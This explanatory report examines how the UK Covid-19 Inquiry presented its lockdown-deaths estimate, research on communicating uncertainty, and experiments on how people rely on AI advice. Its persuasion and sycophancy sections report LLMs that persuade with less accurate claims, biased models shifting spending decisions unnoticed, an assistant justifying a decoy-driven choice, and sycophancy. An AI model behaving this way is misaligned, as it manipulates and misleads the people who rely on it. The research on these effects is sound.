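Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled the epidemic in England's seven NHS regions. The team, which included Neil Ferguson, fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then changed the date of the first lockdown and ran it again. They estimated that 48,600 people had died by 1 July 2020. With a lockdown one week earlier, the model gave 25,600 deaths, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400. The inquiry's figure comes from a subtraction:

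48,600 − 25,600 = 23,000 fewer deaths

23,000 ÷ 48,600 = 47%

The inquiry took its percentage, 48%, from Ferguson's evidence and the study. The one-point difference is unimportant, since 48% of 48,600 is about 23,300. The range matters much more:

48,600 − 38,400 = 10,200 fewer deaths

48,600 − 15,900 = 32,700 fewer deaths

If the model is right, an earlier lockdown would therefore have cut deaths by between 21% and 67%. These limits are approximate because the 48,600 is itself an estimate.

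The central estimate had also changed. A preliminary version of *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), from December 2020, estimated 36,700 deaths in the first wave and 15,700 with an earlier lockdown, a reduction of 21,000, or 57%. Seven months later, the estimated number of deaths avoided was slightly higher, but the percentage reduction was ten percentage points lower.

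Knock and colleagues, like Medley, warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, though earlier autumn restrictions could then have prevented it. They acknowledged that their model underestimated care home deaths in some regions. Other statisticians object, more fundamentally, that R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown began, so the voluntary measures may have achieved much more than the model implies. They also argue that the model gives no sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates. The published interval does not account for the possibility that these statisticians are right.

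### From "could have" to "led to"

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the estimate carefully in its full report of about 800 pages, published in November 2025, but less carefully in the Executive Summary and the shorter "In Brief" version. Hallett also gave the figure in her recorded statement on the *Module 2 Report*. News organisations then simplified it further, as in the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

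| Where the estimate appeared | Wording |
|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | An earlier lockdown "could have reduced" deaths to 25,600 (15,900 to 38,400) |
| Inquiry, full report | It is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths |
| Inquiry, Executive Summary | Modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%" |
| Inquiry, In Brief | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths |
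| Hallett's statement | "The evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%" |
| BBC | The delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" |

Each writer in this chain had less space than the one before and cut the words that seemed least informative, but none of them invented anything. The cuts did the most damage in the Executive Summary, because far more people read a summary than an 800-page report.

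### The regulator's objections

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, looked into the figure after someone raised a concern. It could only advise, because the inquiry lies outside its legal remit. On 19 February 2026 its head, Ed Humpherson (2026), made two criticisms in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. The first was that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48%, given the interval around the estimate and the uncertainty in the model's assumptions, which such intervals do not measure. The second was that the inquiry had misdescribed the counterfactual that the modellers simulated. According to the Executive Summary, only the mandatory lockdown came a week earlier, but Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model also moved the voluntary measures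 of 16 March, such as household quarantine and social distancing, a week earlier.

Suppose daily infections triple each week without measures, double each week under voluntary measures, and fall once a lockdown starts.

| History | 9 March | 16 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1,000 | 3,000; voluntary measures start | 6,000; lockdown starts |
| Only the lockdown comes earlier | 1,000 | 3,000; lockdown starts | Falling |
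| Both come earlier | 1,000; voluntary measures start | 2,000; lockdown starts | Falling |

Bringing only the lockdown forward cuts the peak by half, from 6,000 to 3,000, while bringing both forward cuts it by two thirds, to 2,000. The 23,000 is therefore probably too high an estimate of what an earlier lockdown alone would have achieved, but finding out by how much would require running the model again.

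The difference also affects what ministers have to answer for. The inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. Ministers would have had that information before imposing a lockdown on 16 March, but not before introducing voluntary measures on 9 March. Part of the 23,000 therefore depends on a decision that was harder to make at the time than the one the inquiry criticised them for.

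### What the inquiry conceded

The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah (2026), replied by letter the same day. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and that the Executive Summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty. He said the inquiry had since introduced stronger checks on statistics in the documents that accompany its main reports, and would publish the letter next to the report.

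Connah conceded almost nothing on the counterfactual, replying that the study had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary restrictions and that the regulator's confirmation from Ferguson "does not change the position". The first point is fair. Knock and colleagues wrote only of locking down a week earlier, as Humpherson acknowledged, and a careful reader could have made the same mistake. But that does not justify keeping the wrong description once the modeller has corrected it, and Connah did not promise to change the summary's text. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry mentions the letters on its reports page without explaining the problem.

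Connah's strongest argument was that Hallett had relied on all the evidence and used the model only to illustrate a wider finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. Humpherson did not dispute that finding. One witness, who opposed lockdowns, recalled in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that most witnesses on the subject thought the lockdown had come about a week too late. But many of them knew the same modelling, so their agreement is not fully independent of it. The figure of 23,000 depends on one team's model, whereas "many thousands" can rest on general reasoning about how fast the epidemic was growing.

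### Whether ranges reduce trust

Officials and journalists often leave out ranges because they expect the public to distrust a number presented as uncertain. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this expectation in five experiments with 5,780 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read a short text containing a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence explaining that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

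Participants noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or as a verbal caveat. The range reduced their trust in the figure only slightly, and had little or no effect on their trust in the source. The verbal caveat reduced trust more, perhaps because it leaves readers to guess how wrong the figure might be. One of the experiments tested readers of a real story about the labour market on the BBC News website, and it showed no sign that ranges seriously damage trust outside the laboratory.

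These were mostly figures about the present or recent past, which readers had less reason to dispute than forecasts that lead to restrictions. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner came closer to testing reactions to such forecasts in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), which reports five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans during the pandemic. In some of the experiments, emphasising the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections reduced trust. Playing it down could increase support for science-based policies, but this advantage shrank when participants learned that a projection had later changed a lot, and trust in science sometimes fell.

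In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed British adults a government announcement that was either certain or openly uncertain about a vaccine's effectiveness. Participants then saw evidence that conflicted with the announcement, and those who had read the certain version lost more trust.

Pandemic advisers revise their numbers often, so these results support stating the uncertainty at the start, though they do not show that doing so has no drawbacks. An official who needs people to comply this week and will have left the job by the time the estimate changes has an incentive to sound certain.

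### What people understand by "likely"

Advisers who avoid numbers tend to use words such as "likely" or "a realistic possibility". In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

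Publishing definitions of probability terms does not ensure that the public understands them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives each of its probability terms a numerical meaning. David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public interprets these terms in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the scientists meant. Their estimates were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%. The estimates came closer to the official meaning when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

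### How officials respond to uncertainty

Far fewer experiments involve the people who receive expert advice, and the best of them come from national security and international development rather than public health. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of proposed operations, with the chances of success expressed in either words or numbers. Participants who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to wait for further information, contrary to the common objection that numbers encourage recklessness by making a guess look scientific. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if their judgement was poor to begin with.

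Friedman later collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from nearly 2,000 security officials in NATO countries and their partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The officials were heavily overconfident, though a few minutes of training improved their results. Officials like these also read advisers' ranges, and those used to feeling 90% sure may find an honest range too wide to be useful.

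In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers use ranges, working with participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. Participants estimated the effect of an aid programme, saw the results of a study, and then revised their estimates. They gave too little weight to the width of the study's confidence interval, so a precise study and an imprecise one with the same central result changed their minds by more similar amounts than they should have. They also responded more to good news than to bad. So although restoring the missing range to the inquiry's summary would have been accurate, some ministers would still have remembered only the 23,000.

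### The case against "incredible certitude"

The economist Charles Manski, who criticised Report 9 for "incredible certitude", makes the same criticism of policy analysis in general. He argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and he calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

The share of a population that has been infected is a simple example. Suppose that a country has tested 10% of its people with a perfect test, and 20% of them were positive. If x is the unknown share of infected people among those not tested, then:

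infected share = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × x = 0.02 + 0.9x

With no assumption about how many untested people are infected, the infection rate for the whole population could be anywhere between 2% and 92%. People with symptoms are more likely to seek a test, so an analyst might assume that untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested ones. The range then shrinks to between 2% and 20%. An analyst who assumes that both groups are equally likely to be infected gets exactly 20%, but few people would believe that assumption. Manski wants analysts to publish the whole sequence of results, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from assumptions rather than data.

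Governments rarely ask for forecasts that include a range of uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly responded to an economist's range of forecasts by saying, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski also cites the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress. In March 2010 it estimated that the health reforms known as Obamacare would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no range.

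Johnson had a point, because a minister must choose one policy on one date. A minister can also pick the end of a wide range that suits a decision already made, and opponents of any action can cite the uncertainty as a reason to wait. In a crisis, there may be no time for better modelling. Ferguson argued that "best efforts" modelling, preferably by several teams, is far better than none when events are moving quickly. CovidSim took so much computing power that the Imperial team could vary only a few inputs before publishing Report 9.

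Manski's answer is that people make decisions under uncertainty all the time, and that a single number can lead them to the wrong one. Suppose that a minister must decide whether to reopen now or delay, and that the modellers think a small wave is the more likely outcome. The minister judges the total harm, including the economic cost, as follows:

| Decision | Harm if the wave is small | Harm if the wave is large |
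|---|---|---|
| Reopen now | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 30 | 50 |

If p is the probability of a large wave, the expected harm is 100p from reopening and 30 + 20p from delay, so delay is better whenever p is above 37.5%. A minister who hears only "we expect a small wave" will reopen, whereas one who knew that p was between 40% and 49% would delay, even though a small wave was still more likely. The range is as usable here as a single number, because delay is better throughout it.

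If the modellers cannot give any probability, Manski suggests considering each choice's regret, or how much worse it could turn out than the best alternative. Reopening could cause 50 units more harm than delay if the wave is large, while delay could cause at most 30 more than reopening if it is small, so a minister who wants to limit the largest possible regret will delay. Critics point out that this rule gives great weight to whichever extreme outcomes the analyst includes, and it still requires someone to put the harms on one scale. Ferguson (2023) states in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that nobody in the UK did so systematically in early 2020, and that the government never formally compared the harms of overreacting with those of underreacting.

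Advisers can also use a simpler method to help a minister who wants a clear answer: they can state how wrong an assumption would have to be before the advice changed. Ferguson pointed out that the deaths in Report 9 rise and fall in proportion to the assumed fatality rate, and hospital cases in proportion to the assumed hospitalisation rate. If the virus had been only a third as severe, the best mitigation package would still have left peak demand for critical care at almost three times capacity, instead of eight times. Ferguson believed that SAGE's members had understood this, but conceded that the report could have made it explicit. One more sentence would have been enough to show ministers that they could disagree about the severity and still accept the conclusion.

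### Confidence ratings

A probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is. Someone might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a little-known candidate winning a foreign election. New evidence will hardly change the coin estimate, but one opinion poll could completely change the election estimate. A confidence rating expresses this difference, usually as low, medium or high.

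IPCC authors rate confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. They base the rating on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far it agrees. Where they can also quantify a result, they add a term from a separate scale of likelihood. Intelligence agencies in the UK and the US also separate likelihood from confidence, but they define similar words differently:

| Term | IPCC | UK intelligence | US intelligence |
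|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–100% | 95–99% |
| Very or highly likely | 90–100% | 80–90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25–35% | 20–45% |

A climate scientist and an intelligence analyst who both tell a minister that something is "likely" may be making different claims. American intelligence analysts are also told not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two, but IPCC authors often combine them.

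SAGE had no equally strict system, and its minutes rated confidence only occasionally. Regular ratings could have improved the June 2021 advice on delaying the reopening. A summary could have included both "A four-week delay would cut the peak by a third to a half (high confidence)" and "the peak will be smaller than in earlier waves (low confidence)". An official would then have had to delete the second rating to hide how little anyone knew about the size of the wave.

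Rating only some conclusions may mislead readers, because they do not treat a missing rating as a warning. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. People trusted the information less if the evidence was labelled low quality. Those who saw no label responded much like those who saw "high quality". If officials respond the same way, they trusted every unrated conclusion in SAGE's minutes more than they had reason to. They would also put too much trust in an unlabelled memo from a large language model, in which an error can be worded as confidently as a fact.

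Other labels can act as confidence ratings by accident. In early 2020 SAGE adopted the Imperial team's estimates of the fatality rate as its reasonable worst case. Ferguson thinks this may have contributed to the government's gradual response, because people regard a worst case as unlikely almost by definition. He was defending his own team's work, but the estimates proved about right. Committees can also express too much doubt. In December 2020 SPI-M-O wrote that the cause of the alpha variant's faster spread was "as yet, unclear". Ferguson objected that his team and Public Health England had already ruled out one explanation the committee was still discussing, though he did not think this delayed any decision.

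Scoring a committee's forecasts against outcomes can show whether it is generally too confident or too cautious, but this requires numerical probabilities rather than ratings such as "medium confidence". It can be done even in fields without weekly data. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, using numerical probabilities that the analysts had assigned. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and the errors were mostly due to underconfidence. The analysts were most underconfident on the harder questions and on those most important for policy.

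## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice

Minutes and testimony could not show how far ministers deferred to SAGE, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. They cannot reproduce a minister's job, but they can measure how people use a machine's advice and test whether the usual remedies for deference work.

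### Two kinds of error

In the standard design, participants judge a case, see advice, and judge it again. The experimenter decides beforehand when the advice will be right. For example, 100 officials might each decide whether an applicant qualifies for a grant, see an AI system recommend the opposite answer, and then decide again.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official switched to the AI's answer | 42 | 10 |
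| Official kept the first answer | 18 | 30 |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, which happened in 10 of 40 cases (25%). Under-reliance means rejecting right advice, which happened in 18 of 60 cases (30%). Overall, 72 officials had the right answer, compared with 60 if all had followed the AI and 40 if all had ignored it. A department that knew only that its officials accepted the AI's advice about half the time could not tell whether they were using it well. A general warning about AI errors would probably reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

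Researchers can apply the same definitions to documents. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counted approving an AI-written draft with planted errors as over-reliance and correcting a sound draft as under-reliance. Participants generally judged the flawed drafts less accurately than the sound ones.

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. To show that people defer because the advice comes from a machine, and not just because it is advice, researchers have to compare their responses to identical advice from a machine and from a person.

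### An algorithm against a human expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, compared how people in the Netherlands responded to advice from an algorithm and from human consultants. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They read a personnel officer's comments on each teacher and saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst comments, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had. They told both groups that the score was 95% accurate.

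| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the studies found automation bias. The only statistically significant difference was among the civil servants, who trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. In every group, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst comments.

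This result is only partly reassuring. The task had no right answer, so it could not measure over-reliance by people's errors. Anyone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had good reason to follow the score, so the low figures might reflect under-reliance. The score was also just a number, whereas an LLM can give reasons for its advice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third studies, half the participants saw the lowest score next to a Moroccan surname. Among citizens of Dutch descent in the second study, 12.3% followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% followed it against a teacher with a typical Dutch name. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction. The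 bias was no stronger when the advice came from an algorithm. It appeared larger with the consultants' score, but the groups were too small to establish that.

The civil servants in the third study showed the opposite pattern. They followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0% versus 8.3%). Shortly before the study, a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities had selected claims for checking with a learning algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria. Officials then wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Many were of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

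Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms. A third of the participants named the case when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms trusted the algorithm's score about as much as the consultants'. The researchers acknowledge that the civil servants may instead have given the answers they thought acceptable, especially since a panel linked to the government had invited them. The researchers also could not tell how long the effect would last.

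Earlier studies had found automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where staff use reliable automated systems every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants had too little experience of such systems to trust them, and that deference could grow as officials get used to AI that usually works. A review of research on other automated systems, by the medical informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Officials may therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain as AI models improve.

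### Caseworkers and a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the American food assistance programme once known as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the share of correct ones anywhere from 53% to 100%.

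| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers did better with more accurate chatbots, but the improvement slowed once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with a perfect chatbot averaged 65% on the hard questions, though they could have scored 100% by copying its answers.

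The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, but the same caseworkers also accepted many wrong suggestions. On 35 questions for which the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion, caseworkers answered correctly this often:

| Question | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

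Both errors seem to have occurred because caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following it about 70% of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm:

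break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (gain from a right one + loss from a wrong one)

For easy questions, the chatbot has to be right about four times in five (45 ÷ (10 + 45)) to avoid making caseworkers worse. For hard questions, it has to be right only about one time in six (9 ÷ (46 + 9)). Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the first figure is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that an AI adviser can do the most damage on subjects that staff already understand, where a manager might think it safest. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% of a sample of open-ended ones.

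The conditions were unusually favourable to the chatbot, because caseworkers did not have to write prompts and experts had selected its best suggestions. But 37% of participants failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept these participants in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

### Wrong answers, more confidence

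Wrong advice from an LLM can also make people more confident. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly told to give the tempting answer on about half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

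In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose an LLM and questions for which the advice was almost always wrong, so following it to save effort could not be sensible. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with access to it declined 3%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

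The researchers confirmed that better models would have answered most of these questions correctly, so the fall in accuracy does not show how reliable AI is overall. The drop in "I don't know" answers matters more for policy advice, because officials who respond to a fluent answer as these participants did will be less likely to admit uncertainty as plainly as SPI-M-O did in June 2021.

### Can an LLM correct biased decisions?

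AI advice might also help people avoid their own mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the UK government, tested this on 3,793 British and American adults. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares a group without AI with three groups that had an LLM-based assistant. The first group could choose whether to use it. The report describes the second group both as having to engage with the assistant and as seeing its advice automatically. The third group had a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

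Each scenario was designed to trigger a known bias. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Money already spent should not affect the choice, but without AI, the share who kept the hotel booking was 29 percentage points higher when the room had cost £300 than when it had cost £30. With the assistant's advice, the gap was 16 points.

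| Bias | Measure | No AI | Group given the assistant's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Extra share who kept a worse room after paying more for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share who chose a worse route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Change in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a random high number instead of a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 |

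In the fourth scenario, by contrast, the assistant's advice made people susceptible to a "decoy", an option clearly worse than the expensive one, which sellers sometimes add to make the expensive one look attractive. The decoy had no such effect on people without AI. BIT found that the assistant could recognise and explain the trick but still recommend the expensive option, which shows that an LLM can make a biased choice seem justified.

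The improvements may be smaller than they look. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 70% of those given the advice and 65% of those given the reflective version. Those who stayed may have been more patient or keener on AI. The anchoring question also had a factual answer that an LLM could supply. When BIT took the assistant away and posed similar problems, people who had used it showed no less bias than the others, so they had followed better advice without learning to avoid the biases themselves.

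### Persuasion

An adviser can change what people want to do as well as what they believe. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The models changed opinions most when they packed their replies with factual claims, which an official would normally take as a sign of good advice. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

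In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked people to make a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. By contrast, *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models shifted how people divided public money. The effect did not depend on participants' politics, and most participants did not notice the bias.

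People are poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study found the AI convincing but did not act differently. In *First Impressions*, by Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), shoppers often underestimated how much AI summaries of customer reviews had swayed them. A minister's assurance that the AI was only "one input" is therefore weak evidence of how much it influenced the decision, even if the minister is sincere.

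*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found that talking to an AI made people's choices more alike. Most of the 249 experts surveyed for the paper expected LLMs' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to push choices further apart. If several departments consult the same model, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that they are right.

### The missing experiments on policymakers

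There seem to be no published experiments in which ministers or elected politicians receive advice from an LLM, and there is little research on policy officials. The closest evidence comes from studies of central bank staff, military cadets and people who oversee automated hiring.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff with an AI tool answered questions about a long insurance document in 33 minutes instead of 50, and their answers were 17% better. On a data analysis task, the tool made answers 12% worse. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models are far better at such work. The trial measured the quality of the finished work, not whether staff deferred to the tool.

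Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education, after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

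Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. Cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. They also report that both groups under-relied on the algorithm far more than they over-relied on it. That finding is doubtful because, judging by the number of rounds they counted, they seem to have included people whose first answer already matched the correct advice, so they had no reason to switch.

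*Future directions for BPA*, an OECD chapter on behavioural research in public administration, describes a hiring study in which having a person check the AI did not guarantee better decisions. Participants followed recommendations from an unfair AI system as often as those from a fair one.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

People who record their own view before seeing advice have something to compare it with. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. Similarly, in a study of 278 shoppers, Wang and colleagues found that an AI summary had more influence when people read it before the customer reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either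 position. An AI summary of a public consultation may also have more influence on officials who read it before any of the responses.

Making a judgement before seeing advice only partly protects people from deferring to it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, saw advice and then revised their forecast. When the advice came from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. Someone who had forecast 100 and then saw two AI forecasts of 160 would typically have moved to about 140. Among 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right. Judging first may therefore make an overconfident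 minister harder to correct.

Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not help them because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally accurate. Such confidence labels improve decisions only if they reflect how often the advice is right. Gosciak and colleagues add that even good confidence scores may not help when people and AI make the same mistakes.

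Explaining an AI's advice can make people over-rely on it more. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, showing the AI's written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance. The effect was moderate, accounting for about 9% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose pension investments, and adding a rationale to the AI's advice made no significant difference to how closely they followed it.

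Asking people for their own reasons is more promising, but the evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues cite a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance. BIT's reflective assistant made people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent. However, it did not significantly reduce sunk-cost bias, and more than a third of the people assigned to it gave up before the end.

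**Making people answerable.** Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The figures below are for people who had AI advice.

| Experiment | Correct, without and with payment | "I don't know", without and with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Reminder before every question | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
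| Reminders, and advice shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Payment helped, partly because paid participants asked for AI advice less often when it was optional. But people without AI still said "I don't know" far more often, up to 41% of the time when they were paid. Shaw and Nave likewise found that payment combined with immediate feedback reduced but did not eliminate the harm from wrong AI answers. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to rely more on wrong AI advice, although not every test of that difference was statistically significant. People may see the AI as the safer choice when more is at stake.

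These participants had money at stake but never had to explain their answers, so they were not accountable in Bovens's sense. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested something closer to that in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Being accountable for other things, such as speed, did not reduce errors. A department that holds officials to account for meeting deadlines should not expect this to make them check AI advice more carefully.

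Scrutiny can also make people defer too little. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that participants who worried about how others would see them rejected AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgements. A minister who expects ridicule for taking a chatbot's advice might do the same.

### From caseworkers to ministers

The caseworker results probably apply quite well to officials who look up rules, because the task is similar and the questions have right answers. They apply less well to a minister deciding whether to delay a reopening. No answer key exists for that decision, so the minister can't get the kind of feedback Shaw and Nave provided after each puzzle and may never learn whether the advice was wrong.

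Ministers also usually have hours or days to decide and can ask other people, whereas the cadets had only seconds. Shaw and Nave found that AI made up for some of the effects of time pressure when it was right and still lowered accuracy when it was wrong. A hurried minister therefore has more to gain from good AI advice but is no better protected from bad advice. Participants in most of these experiments worked alone, so they lacked the safeguard of colleagues who could object.

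Ministers may also receive AI advice without knowing it. If an official accepts an AI's wrong suggestion and puts it in a briefing, the minister sees only a memo from a trusted department. Making a judgment before seeing the advice, or seeing a confidence label on it, can then help the minister only if the official passes on where the claim came from.

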